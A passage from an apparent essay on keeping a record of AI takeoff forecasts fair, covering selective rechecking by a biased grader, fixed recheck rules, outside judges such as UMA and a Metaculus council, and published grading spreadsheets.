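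Rules fixed in advance and a public log stop a keeper from inventing a reason after the fact, but not from choosing which grades to recheck. Suppose a record contains ten mistaken grades that favour A and ten that favour B. A keeper who sympathizes with A rechecks only the grades that went against A and corrects the mistakes. Every correction is right, and the log contains good evidence for each one, but the record now has ten errors in A's favour and none in B's.

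The rules should therefore also decide which grades are rechecked. When a start date moves, the keeper should re-grade on the same day every entry that uses it. In the example where AC moves back to December 2027, the correction puts B ahead of A, and nobody should be able to apply it to only one of them. The keeper could also recheck a random tenth of resolved entries each year and log all requests for a re-grade, including refused ones.

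It also helps if someone other than the keeper makes the final decision. Polymarket's own clarifications are generally only guidance, as the Polymarket Guide explains, and UMA, a separate system for settling disputes, makes the final decision. Metaculus names a Resolution Council of one or more people for questions it thinks could be among the most important 1% on the site, and it can replace members who become unavailable. A takeoff record that runs to 2040 will probably need replacement judges too.

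Outsiders can check the grading if they have the data. Lifland and Kokotajlo were not neutral graders, since they graded their own scenario, but they published every quantitative prediction and its resolution in a spreadsheet. Anyone who doubts their 65% figure can change a resolution they disagree with and see how much the figure changes.
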